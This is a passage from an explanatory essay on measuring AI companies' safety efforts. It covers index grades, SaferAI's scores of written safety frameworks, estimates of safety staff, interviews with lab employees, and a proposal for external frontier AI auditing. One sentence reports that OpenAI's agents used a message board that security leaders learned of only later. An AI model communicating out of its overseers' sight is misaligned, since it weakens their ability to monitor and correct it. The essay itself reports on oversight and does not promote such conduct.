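Comparing safety grades with models' capabilities would run into similar problems. The institute left out most weaker developers because it chose companies partly by their position on Arena, the leaderboard on which Meta had entered a specially tuned Llama 4. Among the companies it graded, the two with the highest safety grades also build some of the most capable models. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were level on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. Safety work has evidently not stopped these companies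 from building leading models, but their success may owe more to money and talent than to safety.

### Scores for written commitments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers only what companies have committed to in writing. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

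The low scores partly reflect how new the field is. But the researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. On the governance criteria it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Companies can copy many governance practices from older industries. For example, most of the frameworks did not provide for an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company could fix either of these without a scientific advance.

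The researchers based every score, including those for risk culture, on the companies' own documents, and quoted the sentences behind it. They recognise that a written commitment may not match what a company does. A firm whose engineers regularly stop dangerous tests would score badly if its framework didn't mention this, while a firm with frightened staff could score well by promising an open culture. The scores are still useful to regulators and employees, who can hold a company to a clear promise more easily than to a vague one.

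The index and this study are also not fully independent of each other. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade frameworks, although its own panel decided the grades. A high ranking for a company's framework in both is therefore closer to one finding than to two independent ones.

### Counting safety staff

Headcounts seem to offer firmer evidence, because hiring people costs more than writing a policy. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, a March 2026 Mint column by Parmy Olson, reports an estimate of the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies declined to give Olson figures, so she asked the research firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Of the 373, 119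 worked at Anthropic.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people on temporary fellowships and outsiders rewarded for finding faults, but it would have missed staff whose online profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low, though none provided better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. Musk similarly defended xAI by saying that safety was everyone's job, and outsiders can't check either claim from a headcount.

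The Future of Life Institute also asked companies how many technical staff worked on safety. Only Z.ai, which received an overall grade of D−, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI and Meta named their teams but didn't say how large they were.

Research output is also hard to compare. *safety blogs* describes a study of 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The study used an AI model to decide from the titles which ones were about safety. *how much of ai labs research is safety* advises readers to discount the difference between DeepMind and the other two, because listing a paper in an index differs from putting a post on a company's front page.

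### Asking staff directly

Interviews can reveal what headcounts and documents miss, if they include a fair range of people. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published interviews with current and former employees of AI laboratories about whether AI threatens human survival. Zvi, who describes them in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, writes that such interviews tend to involve former staff because companies discourage current employees from talking, mainly through cultural pressure.

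Former employees may speak more freely, but some left because they were unhappy. Interviews like these can reveal a problem but not how many employees see it. The newspaper investigations of OpenAI and xAI have the same limitation, though reporters could check some accounts against internal documents. To compare companies properly, researchers would need to ask a random sample of current staff at each one the same questions and protect their identities.

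In *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and his colleagues propose giving outside auditors that kind of access. The auditors would interview staff and examine how a company makes decisions, trains its models and divides up its computing power. An auditor with those records could have told OpenAI's board whether the Superalignment team was getting the 20% of computing power it had been promised. OpenAI's agents were also using a message board, and interviews might have uncovered it before the leaders in charge of security learned about it.

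Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing different parts of a company on different schedules. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing areas, such as governance and safety culture, in depth, and hold extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor what changes daily. Regular reviews of culture would help with the problem that Beus and colleagues identified, because auditors would have staff's answers from before and after an accident.

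Brundage and colleagues also set out four levels of assurance, and they want the leading developers to reach the second soon. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they get more private information and a wider view of the organisation. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice.

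Even if auditors have access, an engineer who fears dismissal may be as guarded with them as with a manager, especially if the company is paying for the audit. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. They also call for work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.
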